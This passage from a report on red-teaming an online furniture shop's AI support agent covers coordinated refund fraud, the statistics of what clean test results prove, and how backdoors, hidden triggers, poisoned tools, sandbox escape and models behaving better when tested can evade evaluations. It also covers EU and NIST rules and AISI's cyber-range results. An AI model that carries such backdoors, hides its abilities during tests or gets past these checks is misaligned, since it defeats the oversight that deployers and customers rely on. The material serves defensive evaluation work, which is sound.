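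A discussion exercise can cover group attacks that the shop can't run, such as one through the courier's agent. The shop could give each participant a different piece of an invented incident. A customer service worker hears about several cracked lamps, the warehouse manager knows that none has come back, and the payments company reports that four refunds went to the same card. The person running the discussion watches whether they share these facts and how long it takes. This would show whether the shop has the same weakness as in OpenAI's case, where people in the company had seen early signs but the information didn't reach those who needed it.

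### Limits on linking accounts

To score a group in real use, a company has to decide which accounts belong together, and it may be wrong. People in one household share an address and perhaps a payment card, while a careful gang may share neither. Suppose the shop has 50,000 customer accounts and uses a rule that catches all ten fraudsters but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 510 accounts, only 2% of them the gang's. Staff would have to look at other evidence before freezing accounts, because about 500 of those flagged would belong to honest customers.

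Linking accounts also combines personal information that customers may have given for other reasons. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that defences against split requests need further evidence or controls, such as reliable links between identities. They also note that strong identity checks take some access and privacy away from users.

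The testers can avoid most of this by using invented customers in the sandbox. They would need real records to measure how many honest customers a linking rule would flag, and the shop should ask its lawyers about using them before the exercise. The rules of engagement should say which records the testers may combine, who may see the results and when the shop will delete them.

Each company in the chain can link only the activity it sees. The AI company may receive all of the shop's conversations through a single business account, so it might be unable to tell ten customers from one unless the shop sends an identifier for each. The shop can't see whether the same people are using another retailer's assistant. If the two companies agree to share warnings, a test can check whether they do. One tester could trigger a harmless warning at the AI company, and another could record whether it reaches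 anyone at the shop.

Some controls work without identifying anyone. The shop could require a photograph of the damage, or have staff review every further refund on a product after the third claim in a day. The second rule would have stopped the ten lamp claims after £135 in refunds, without linking any accounts. It would also send claims from a bad batch to staff, who would at least learn that the lamps were arriving broken.

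## What a clean result proves and how to report it

After 30 days of testing, the furniture shop's manager may learn that none of the attacks worked. This clean result is good evidence of safety if a flawed agent would probably have failed the same tests, but the shop has learned little if such an agent would probably have passed, however many prompts the testers sent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how a team can calculate this before testing starts.

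### Comparing a flawed system with a sound one

Kaur's calculation begins with two hypotheses. Under H1, the system's risk is too high, and under H0, it is acceptable. The tester then needs three numbers:

- q1 is the probability that one trial produces a failure if the system is flawed.
- q0 is the probability that one trial produces a failure if the system is sound. It can be above zero, because even an acceptable system may fail occasionally.
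- n is the number of independent trials.

A flawed system passes one trial with probability 1 − q1. To find its chance of passing n independent trials, the tester multiplies that probability by itself n times. The same method, starting from 1 − q0, gives the sound system's chance. Dividing the flawed system's chance by the sound system's gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

Likelihood ratio = ((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))ⁿ

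The tester multiplies the earlier odds of a flaw by this ratio. A ratio of 0.1 divides the odds by 10, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a flawed model fails on one prompt in 1,000, a sound model fails half as often, and testers send 520 prompts without seeing a failure. A flawed model is (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, times as likely as a sound one to produce this result. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being flawed should now put the chance at about 44%, a small change for 520 prompts. If the failure rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to about 7%. Kaur uses a sound model that fails half as often because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most commonly claim.

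### Zero failures in 520 prompts

AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, testers can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate by finding the rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts, so they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of prompts, gives 0.58%.

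A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still be within this limit. It would pass the 520-prompt test with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. In a service that received 10,000 similar prompts a day, it would fail about ten times a day. To bring its chance of passing below 5%, the testers would need about 2,995 prompts.

Kaur gives the same figures for other failure rates. The largest of the eight test collections in the analysis has 2,100 prompts. In the last column, the sound model again fails half as often as the flawed one.

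| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance of passing below 5% | Prompts needed to cut the odds of a flaw to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | About 0% | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

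The first row supports Kaur's argument against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. If a flaw causes frequent failures, seeing none in a few hundred prompts is meaningful evidence against it. When a flawed model fails once in 100 prompts, even one failure in 520 cuts the odds of a flaw to about a seventh of what they were, because a flawed model should have failed about five times. A clean run is less informative when failures are rarer. If a flawed model fails on less than about 0.13% of prompts, a single failure in 520 is stronger evidence than a clean run.

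The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, this regulator should require a ratio of 0.01, and the last column shows how many prompts that takes. The shop could do the same calculation with the costs of fraudulent refunds and a late launch.

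Adding prompts stops being practical when failures are very rare. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most a developer could reasonably run. If the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run of that size would not halve the odds of a flaw, and the developer needs other kinds of evidence. A more sensitive scoring rule can also help, because counting partly harmful answers as failures makes failures more common and easier to detect.

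Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on the failure rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model's failure rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is only 22.6%. So a developer could have good evidence that a new model seldom fails but little evidence that it is safer than the old one.

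### Tests that flawed and sound systems both pass

If q1 and q0 are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1 for any number of trials, so a clean result is no evidence either way. This is true even if the attack usually succeeds. For example, if a team's method breaks 90% of flawed systems and 90% of sound ones, its failure to break the shop's agent doesn't help the shop tell whether the agent is flawed or sound.

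The next table combines Kaur's illustrative figures with the case of a hidden trigger. The last column assumes the team began with a 50% estimate.

| Test | q1 | q0 | Trials | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 | 0.77 | 44% |
| Campaign that seldom breaks sound systems | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Campaign that often breaks sound systems | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
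| Campaign that breaks both equally often | 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 | 50% |
| Trigger test whose prompts never contain the trigger | 0 | 0 | Any number | 1 | 50% |

Each campaign breaks 90% of flawed systems, but one of the better kind provides more evidence than five of the weaker kind. At the failure rates in the first row, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that one campaign. Attack success rate, the standard score for red-teaming, is the same for both kinds because it leaves out how often they break sound systems.

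A perfectly hidden backdoor produces the last row, because both failure rates are zero without the trigger. The shop's date test, with ten tasks on each of 730 days, could return 7,300 clean results. That would put an upper bound of about 0.04% on the failure rate for similar prompts, but it would not detect a backdoor that responds only to a product the tasks never mention.

Backdoors that leak into ordinary behaviour may be only slightly easier to catch. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger-free prompts missed 35 of 41 backdoored models. If every clean model would also pass, then passing the whole set of prompts has a likelihood ratio of 35/41, or 0.85, and would lower a 50% chance of such a backdoor only to 46%.

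Prompting has the same weakness against supply-chain and coordinated attacks in which each of the agent's answers looks normal, and more prompts would not help.

Kaur argues more broadly that zero failures on test prompts sets no limit on failures in real use unless the testers have some reason to think the prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real users. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another, while their similarity to the users' queries was below 0.06. Most of those users were not attackers, so the benchmarks might resemble real attacks more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could settle the question.

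### Measuring the test with a positive control

A team can estimate q1 by running its test on positive controls, which are systems known to be flawed, and measuring the share it catches. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, a reader can't calculate how much evidence a clean result provides.

Suppose the adapter's seller supplies ten copies with harmless hidden behaviours and ten without, and the shop runs the same automated search on all 20. The search finds eight of the ten planted behaviours and raises one false alarm, so q1 is about 0.8 and q0 about 0.1. A clean search of the real adapter then has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. If the shop initially put the chance of a hidden behaviour in the adapter at 50%, it should now put it at 18%.

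However, ten flawed copies are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. Finding eight of them is consistent with a true rate as low as 44%. At that rate, a clean search would reduce the estimate from 50% only to about 38%. More controls would narrow the range, and with an automated search, adding them would mostly take machine time.

The same calculation applies to Microsoft's scanner, which caught 36 of 41 fixed-phrase backdoors and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. If these rates hold, a clean scan would cut the odds of a similar backdoor to about an eighth of what they were before the scan. The detection rate, q1, could be much lower for a backdoor that steals data or responds to the meaning of a request, and a clean scan would then reduce the odds by less.

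Estimating q0 is harder because the team needs a system it knows is acceptable. If it can't find one, it can use the highest plausible value of q0. This understates the evidence from a clean result, which is safer than overstating it. Retesting every apparent failure keeps q0 low by removing false alarms.

A model may behave better than it would in real use if it detects that it is being tested. If the control model doesn't do this, the test can look more reliable than it is.

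### What counts as one trial

The formula requires independent trials, but red teamers seldom work that way. An expert who sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the last reply is running a single search. If the approach is wrong, all 100 prompts may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. For a second trial, the team has to start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

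Under this rule, eight days of adaptive attacks on the shop's chat window by one tester would count as one trial. A campaign that breaks 90% of flawed systems and 85% of sound ones has a ratio of 0.67. If the team counted its 100 prompts as 100 trials, the formula would give a ratio close to zero, making modest evidence look nearly certain. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

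Fixed prompts also provide less evidence if they resemble one another. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a related group and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results.

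With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. This is a rough guide, and Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the groups to calculate the reported limit.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why the unit of counting matters. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The failure rate for individual responses, which are what users receive, therefore can't be worked out from the published figures.

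### Assumptions behind the figures

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the bound for zero failures dates from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. Kaur's contribution is applying it to the design of AI tests. The failure rates are less certain than the formula, because developers publish few estimates of how often their models fail and Kaur had to choose plausible ones. Other rates would change the percentages, but a few hundred prompts would still be enough to be useful for detecting a 1% failure rate and too few for one in 10,000.

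What a clean result proves also depends on the definition of a sound model. In a test of 520 prompts, a flawed model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 is 0.77 times as likely to produce a clean result as a sound model that fails half as often. If a sound model is one that never fails, the ratio is 0.59. Either definition is acceptable, but a report has to state which one it uses.

The figures for adaptive campaigns are illustrative, and no team has measured them for a real method. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare failures more efficiently than the limits for fixed prompts suggest. Showing that they can would make clean results from such attacks more informative.

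Readers may disagree about the odds before the test. A manager who trusts the adapter's seller might start at 1%, and a more suspicious one at 20%. With a ratio of 0.22, their estimates would fall to about 0.2% and 5%. If the report gives the ratio, each of them can apply it to their own starting estimate, rather than having to accept a final probability that also depends on the testers' opinion of the seller.

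### What to include in the report

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer completes for each model and type of harm. It covers what the testers did, how many independent trials they ran, how well the test distinguishes flawed systems from sound ones, and the strongest claim that the result supports. For the shop's search of the adapter, the main entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
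|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Improper refunds caused by a behaviour that the adapter's seller planted |
| Procedure | Automated search across dates, products and customers in a sandbox |
| Trial unit and number | One complete search, run once |
| Failures | None |
| q1 and the control behind it | 0.8, from ten copies with planted behaviours |
| q0 and the control behind it | 0.1, from ten clean copies |
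| Likelihood ratio | 0.22 |
| Strongest supported claim | The odds of a behaviour like the planted ones fell to 22% of their starting value |
| Difference from real use | Invented customers, and no messages from the courier's agent |

For a fixed set of prompts, the template also includes the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between results, and an upper bound on the failure rate. Other fields cover whether the model behaves consistently when testers reword a prompt, and how it responds to types of attack outside the original set.

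In the template, the effective number of trials is based on the number of responses per prompt, but related prompts also reduce the effective number, as Kaur explains elsewhere in the paper. A developer that collected one response to each of 520 near-identical prompts could correctly fill in the field with 520 effective trials. The report should describe groups of related prompts as well as repeated responses.

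Most of this information already exists when a test ends, so reporting it takes little extra work. The main exceptions are q1 and q0, which still have to be measured. Yet in a preliminary review of nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine gave enough information to correct for related results. The disclosures date from 2023 to May 2025, so they don't show whether later reports are better.

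The template describes tests that took place, so it has no field for threats that nobody tested. OWASP AI Exchange addresses this by advising teams to treat coverage gaps as findings. Its guide recommends stating which layers of an agent the team tested (the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and the messages between agents), to what depth and with how many test cases. For retrieval systems, the list should include document sources and the access limits between users. Under this guidance, the team should report an untested route into the document store as a finding rather than assume it is safe.

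The shop's report could therefore put its list of 21 unexamined cells next to the table of clean results.

Kaur also recommends that developers publish, before they see any results, the harms they will test, the failure rates they want to detect and the rules for deciding on release. This prevents them from redefining success afterwards. Kaur further proposes that independent bodies keep private collections of test prompts, since models can learn public ones, and that outsiders check whether a test's design supports the developer's claims.

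### Could a list of gaps guide attackers?

Attackers might use a public list of untested threats to decide where to look. If the shop announced that nobody had tested a group attack through the courier's agent, a gang might try one. The risk is more serious for a small company than for a large one because it may take months to close the gap.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Customers and managers who don't know about a gap can't limit the agent's permissions or demand another test. An attacker doesn't need the report to try poisoned documents or several accounts, since researchers and AI companies have already described both methods publicly. A company can also cite security to hide an omission that is embarrassing rather than dangerous. Neither Kaur nor OWASP offers data on how often attackers use such disclosures, so the size of the risk from disclosure is uncertain.

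Detailed disclosures can help attackers. "We have not tested attacks by coordinated groups" gives an attacker very little to use, but "Any employee can edit the refund policy, and nobody reviews the changes" nearly explains how to carry out an attack. The shop should fix that weakness before describing it to outsiders. It could give the full list to its managers, insurers and main suppliers, and publish only the categories of threat that it did and didn't test.

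European rules already separate these audiences. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep confidential any documentation, including trade secrets, that they obtain from developers of the most capable models. Developers that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, can't delay or block publication of outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase a large-scale risk. To qualify for this protection, evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and avoid endangering the public. The rule applies to findings, but a company could set a similar deadline for coverage gaps, keeping the details private for a month while it tests or limits the exposed part.

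### Legal duties and official guidance in December 2026

As of December 2026, the EU's main adversarial testing requirement applies only to developers of the most capable models. A separate requirement on data poisoning will apply to other systems from December 2027.

| Rule or guidance | Who it covers | Content on poisoning or adversarial testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duty to conduct and document adversarial testing | Applies, and the EU can enforce it |
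| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Red-teaming as one possible method; checks of training data for tampering | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Anyone who wants to use it | Descriptions of attacks, including poisoning, and of defences | Final since March 2025 |

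Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their developers must test them to identify and reduce that risk, and must protect the models and the computers that run them from attack. According to *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), models already on the market by August 2025 have a two-year grace period.

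The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models a year later, on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). If talks are not enough, it can demand information, examine a model itself, require changes or have the model withdrawn.

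Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission. CSET describes the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code's examples of suitable methods include red-teaming, benchmarks, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. A developer could use model organisms as positive controls.

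Several of the code's other provisions would make a clean result more informative. Signatories must match the abilities of the attackers they are concerned about and give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities during a test. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a confidential report to the AI Office, signatories must include all relevant results, explain how they obtained them, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation (European Commission, 2025). The code's list of required test information has no separate entry for positive controls or untested threats.

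The code treats poisoning mainly as a security problem. Its measures against insiders include "checking training data for indications of tampering", to reduce the risk of sabotage. A developer can use a different measure if it achieves the same aim and the developer explains the choice. The code also exempts a model from all its security measures if a more capable model is openly downloadable. A buyer therefore can't assume that every developer that signed the code has checked its training data.

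The code also covers a narrow range of harms. It requires signatories to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk, which gives developers a reason to test groups of agents. But an adapter that pays improper refunds to customers of one furniture shop would fall well outside these four risks.

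The EU AI Act's *Article 15* is more explicit about poisoning. Systems classed as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and credit decisions, must resist outsiders' attempts to change how they work. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (defined in the article as tampering with pre-trained components used in training). The article doesn't require a red-team exercise or a set number of tests, and it doesn't name coordinated attacks or hidden triggers. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and want their analysis to inform the technical standards that will implement them.

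Those duties have not started, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A high-risk system sold in 2026 could therefore operate for years without being subject to Article 15's requirement to defend against poisoned data.

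The shop's support agent probably isn't a high-risk system, and the shop doesn't develop a general-purpose model, so neither Article 15 nor Article 55 would require the shop to look for a hidden trigger in its adapter. If the shop served customers in the EU, transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 would require the agent to tell them they were talking to an AI.

In the United States, NIST offers voluntary guidance. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) page lists the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as final. NIST is also adapting the federal government's catalogue of security controls to AI. Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, reports that the plan responds to risks such as model tampering and insecure training data. By January 2026, NIST had a draft outline of one part of the project, on systems that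 make predictions (NIST, 2026). Planners can use the outline to think of controls, but suppliers can't yet claim to comply with it.

NIST's newer work on evaluation is closer to Kaur's subject, but most of it concerns benchmarks. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a first draft of recommended practices. A separate NIST report applies statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and finds that the statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In August, NIST published a draft method for organisations designing their own evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports.

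International guidance leaves a similar gap. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluators on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results from its scope. The shop therefore can't point its suppliers to an official form for reporting what a clean red-team result proves. Instead, it can write its own requirements into the adapter contract, including the results of positive controls, the number of independent trials and a list of threats the seller has not tested.

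## Keeping the threat model current

The furniture shop's test results cover one version of its agent and the attackers its planners had in mind then. The AI company may later replace the base model, or the adapter's seller may send an update. Threats can also change while the shop's system stays the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new attack methods can require new safeguards even when a model's abilities have not changed.

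### Ownership and review events

The threat model needs a named owner who keeps the document, decides what to add and dates each change. At the shop, this should probably be the manager who runs the support agent rather than an outside red team, which leaves when its contract ends. Buyers are the first to hear about a new supplier, and engineers the first to hear about a new tool, so both need to tell the owner before the change goes live. A second person should check that reviews take place. Stelling and colleagues similarly expect AI developers to state who does each job and who verifies it.

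Some events should lead to a review straight away:

| Event | What the owner reconsiders | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the base model or adapter | Threats that the old version resisted | Chat attacks and the search for hidden behaviour |
| New supplier | Who can now alter a component | Provenance checks and a sandboxed trial |
| New tool | What an attacker could make the agent do with it | Hidden instructions, and improper requests sent directly to the tool |
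| Wider permission | The largest loss from one action, and from many small ones | Group refund claims |
| Incident at the shop or in a similar system | Whether the threat model listed the attack, and why the controls missed it | A replay of the incident in the sandbox |

These reviews can be short. If the payments company adds a tool for issuing gift cards, the owner might spend an hour listing new threats and then ask for a day of testing. The owner should also record any decision to change nothing, and why, or the next reviewer may mistake it for an oversight.

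### How fast assumptions about attackers age

Twelve of the 36 cells in the shop's grid concern suppliers and insiders, because they can change components directly. An outsider who broke into the shop's network could also change components, for example by rewriting the refund policy. In early 2026, the shop might have assumed that few outsiders had the skill to break in, and that those who did would choose a richer target. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this assumption is already out of date.

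The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for AI models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish the range.

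| Reported | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| 1 December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
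| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that it has stronger security than The Last Ones and that its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

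Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the attacker: AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. AISI says the results don't show what the models would do in public use, where the safeguards are on. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that didn't finish.

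Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between April and December. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 65%, while 12 in 12 on a harder network are consistent with a rate as low as 74%. It is less clear how much the lack of defenders and the extra access helped. In April, AISI had warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models, and said it planned to test models against active monitoring and live incident response.

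The results also show why a new model version should lead to a review. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a network that its successors always beat. A model can also change while keeping its name. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed an industrial range that the earlier one could not finish (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). The shop should therefore ask the AI company for the exact version of its base model and for notice of any change.

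Safeguards on public models may not protect the shop for long, because attackers can remove them from open-weight models. In a study of progress up to February 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were closer to the best closed models on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that the finding can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps. If the 2025 gap is still a fair guide, attackers will probably have models comparable to December's, without safeguards, before the end of 2027.

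Reports of real attacks changed quickly too. Martin (2026) wrote on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attackers were using software originally designed for red-teaming, but the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The shop may therefore need few new entries in its threat model, but it should rate some existing ones, such as a stolen staff login, as more likely.

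These dates can help the shop decide how often to review its threat model when no event forces a review. If it reviewed only each January, its assumptions throughout 2026 would have predated all of these results. With quarterly reviews in September and December, it would have picked up the NCSC's warning within about a month. A reasonable schedule would be a full review every quarter and a half-hour check of outside sources every month. No study cited here compares review intervals, so the shop should adjust the schedule if its reviews keep finding nothing or finding things too late.

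### Sources of new threats

The monthly check should draw on sources with different weaknesses.

| Source | Speed | Reliability | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly releases | Good, with an evidence grade for each technique | Attacks that nobody has submitted |
| OWASP lists | New editions a year or more apart | Fairly good, combining expert votes with incident data | Number of attackers, and timing |
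| NIST taxonomy | Slow, with the current edition dating from March 2025 | Good for definitions | Recent attacks |
| Incident databases | Days or weeks after a public report | Varies with the original report | Harms that nobody noticed or reported |
| Company threat reports | Often months after the activity | Good on details, but companies choose what to publish | Activity on other companies' services |
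| Government advisories | Days to months | Usually good, with information from victims and intelligence agencies | Details needed to design a test |
| The shop's own logs | Immediate | Direct evidence about this agent | Attacks that leave no record or haven't started |

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced the move from less frequent to monthly releases in May, along with a faster process for investigating major incidents. The data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists the date each entry last changed, so an owner can review only the entries that have changed. It also labels techniques by the type of system they affect, such as generative AI, agents or ordinary company computers. This report used version 2026.07, and the owner should check for a later one.

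Several recent additions to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue concern threats that exercises tend to miss. An unofficial guide, also titled *MITRE ATLAS*, lists two from February 2026. In one, an attacker publishes a poisoned tool for other people's agents to use. In the other, an attacker uses an agent's tools to break out of its isolated environment. The guide includes a warning that its version numbers and counts come mainly from a security vendor. In 2025, MITRE ATLAS added a form of prompt injection that waits for a trigger. This resembles a time bomb, but the hidden instruction is in something the agent reads, not in the model.

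ATLAS depends on people submitting what they find. The security company Trend Micro contributed a case study of data poisoning against an AI model in the cloud. In the same research, it found more than 8,000 exposed registries, which hold the packaged software that companies load, and 70% of them let outsiders make changes. Trend Micro noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. By May 2026 there were 57, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Vendors have a commercial reason to submit attacks that their products address, while companies that have been attacked may prefer not to disclose it. The number of entries on a threat is therefore not a reliable measure of how common it is.

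OWASP's August 2026 list for language-model applications moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. Supply chain and poisoning each dropped one place, but the rankings are relative, so neither threat has necessarily become smaller. OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, has entries on agents' supply chains, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents.

OWASP's guide for multi-agent systems is older. According to Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, version 1.0 only partly covered two threats: backdoors that let copies of a model coordinate in secret, and attackers who use AI to deceive or blackmail the people who maintain open-source software. The second threat has a precedent in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, where an attacker spent years winning a volunteer's trust before adding a backdoor in 2024. The shop could respond by asking how many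 people maintain each of its most important packages, and whether one of them can publish a release alone.

NIST's taxonomy has no 2026 edition, so it is more useful for describing threats consistently than for learning about new ones. MITRE's ATT&CK is more current. In October 2026, MITRE added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

Incident databases come in two main kinds. Collections such as the AI Incident Database record harm that AI systems have caused, mostly from news reports, so they share the press's bias toward English-language stories. Vulnerability databases record flaws in particular products. The shop could learn from a vulnerability database that one of its packages is unsafe, but it would find no entry for ten customers who claim refunds on undamaged lamps, because no product is flawed. A news-based database would include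 that fraud only if a journalist had heard about it. The shop's own refund records are likely to be the earliest source for this kind of attack.

Government advisories can be authoritative but hard to turn into tests. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That is a good reason for a review, but the owner still has to work out which of the shop's assumptions it affects.

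### From a public disclosure to a new test

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, shows how a disclosure about somebody else's system can lead to a new test. Early in 2026, a flaw in OpenClaw received an entry in CVE, the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of attacks on OpenClaw. MITRE matched the attackers' actions to techniques in ATLAS, diagrammed their order, and identified the "chokepoint techniques" that the attacks relied on. According to the unofficial ATLAS guide, the investigation identified seven new techniques, and one resulting case study covers exposed control interfaces, the pages where an owner manages an agent.

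The furniture shop doesn't use OpenClaw, so a search for affected software would find nothing. But its support agent also has a control page, where staff edit the system prompt and choose which tools the agent may use. The owner could take the following steps:

1. *Add the threat.* "An outsider with no staff login reaches the agent's control page and gives the agent permission to pay larger refunds."
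2. *Check the existing coverage.* The grid already has a cell for a lone outsider and the tools, but the tester assigned to it only tried to talk the agent into a refund.
3. *Prepare a positive control.* An engineer deliberately leaves one control page open on a sandbox copy.
4. *Run the test.* From a computer outside the shop's network, a tester looks for control pages and tries to change a harmless setting on any that open.
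5. *Judge the result.* The test counts only if the tester finds the page left open on purpose. The shop passes if no other page accepts a change and its monitoring records the attempts.
6. *Schedule a repeat.* The shop runs the test again whenever it changes its hosting or adds a tool.

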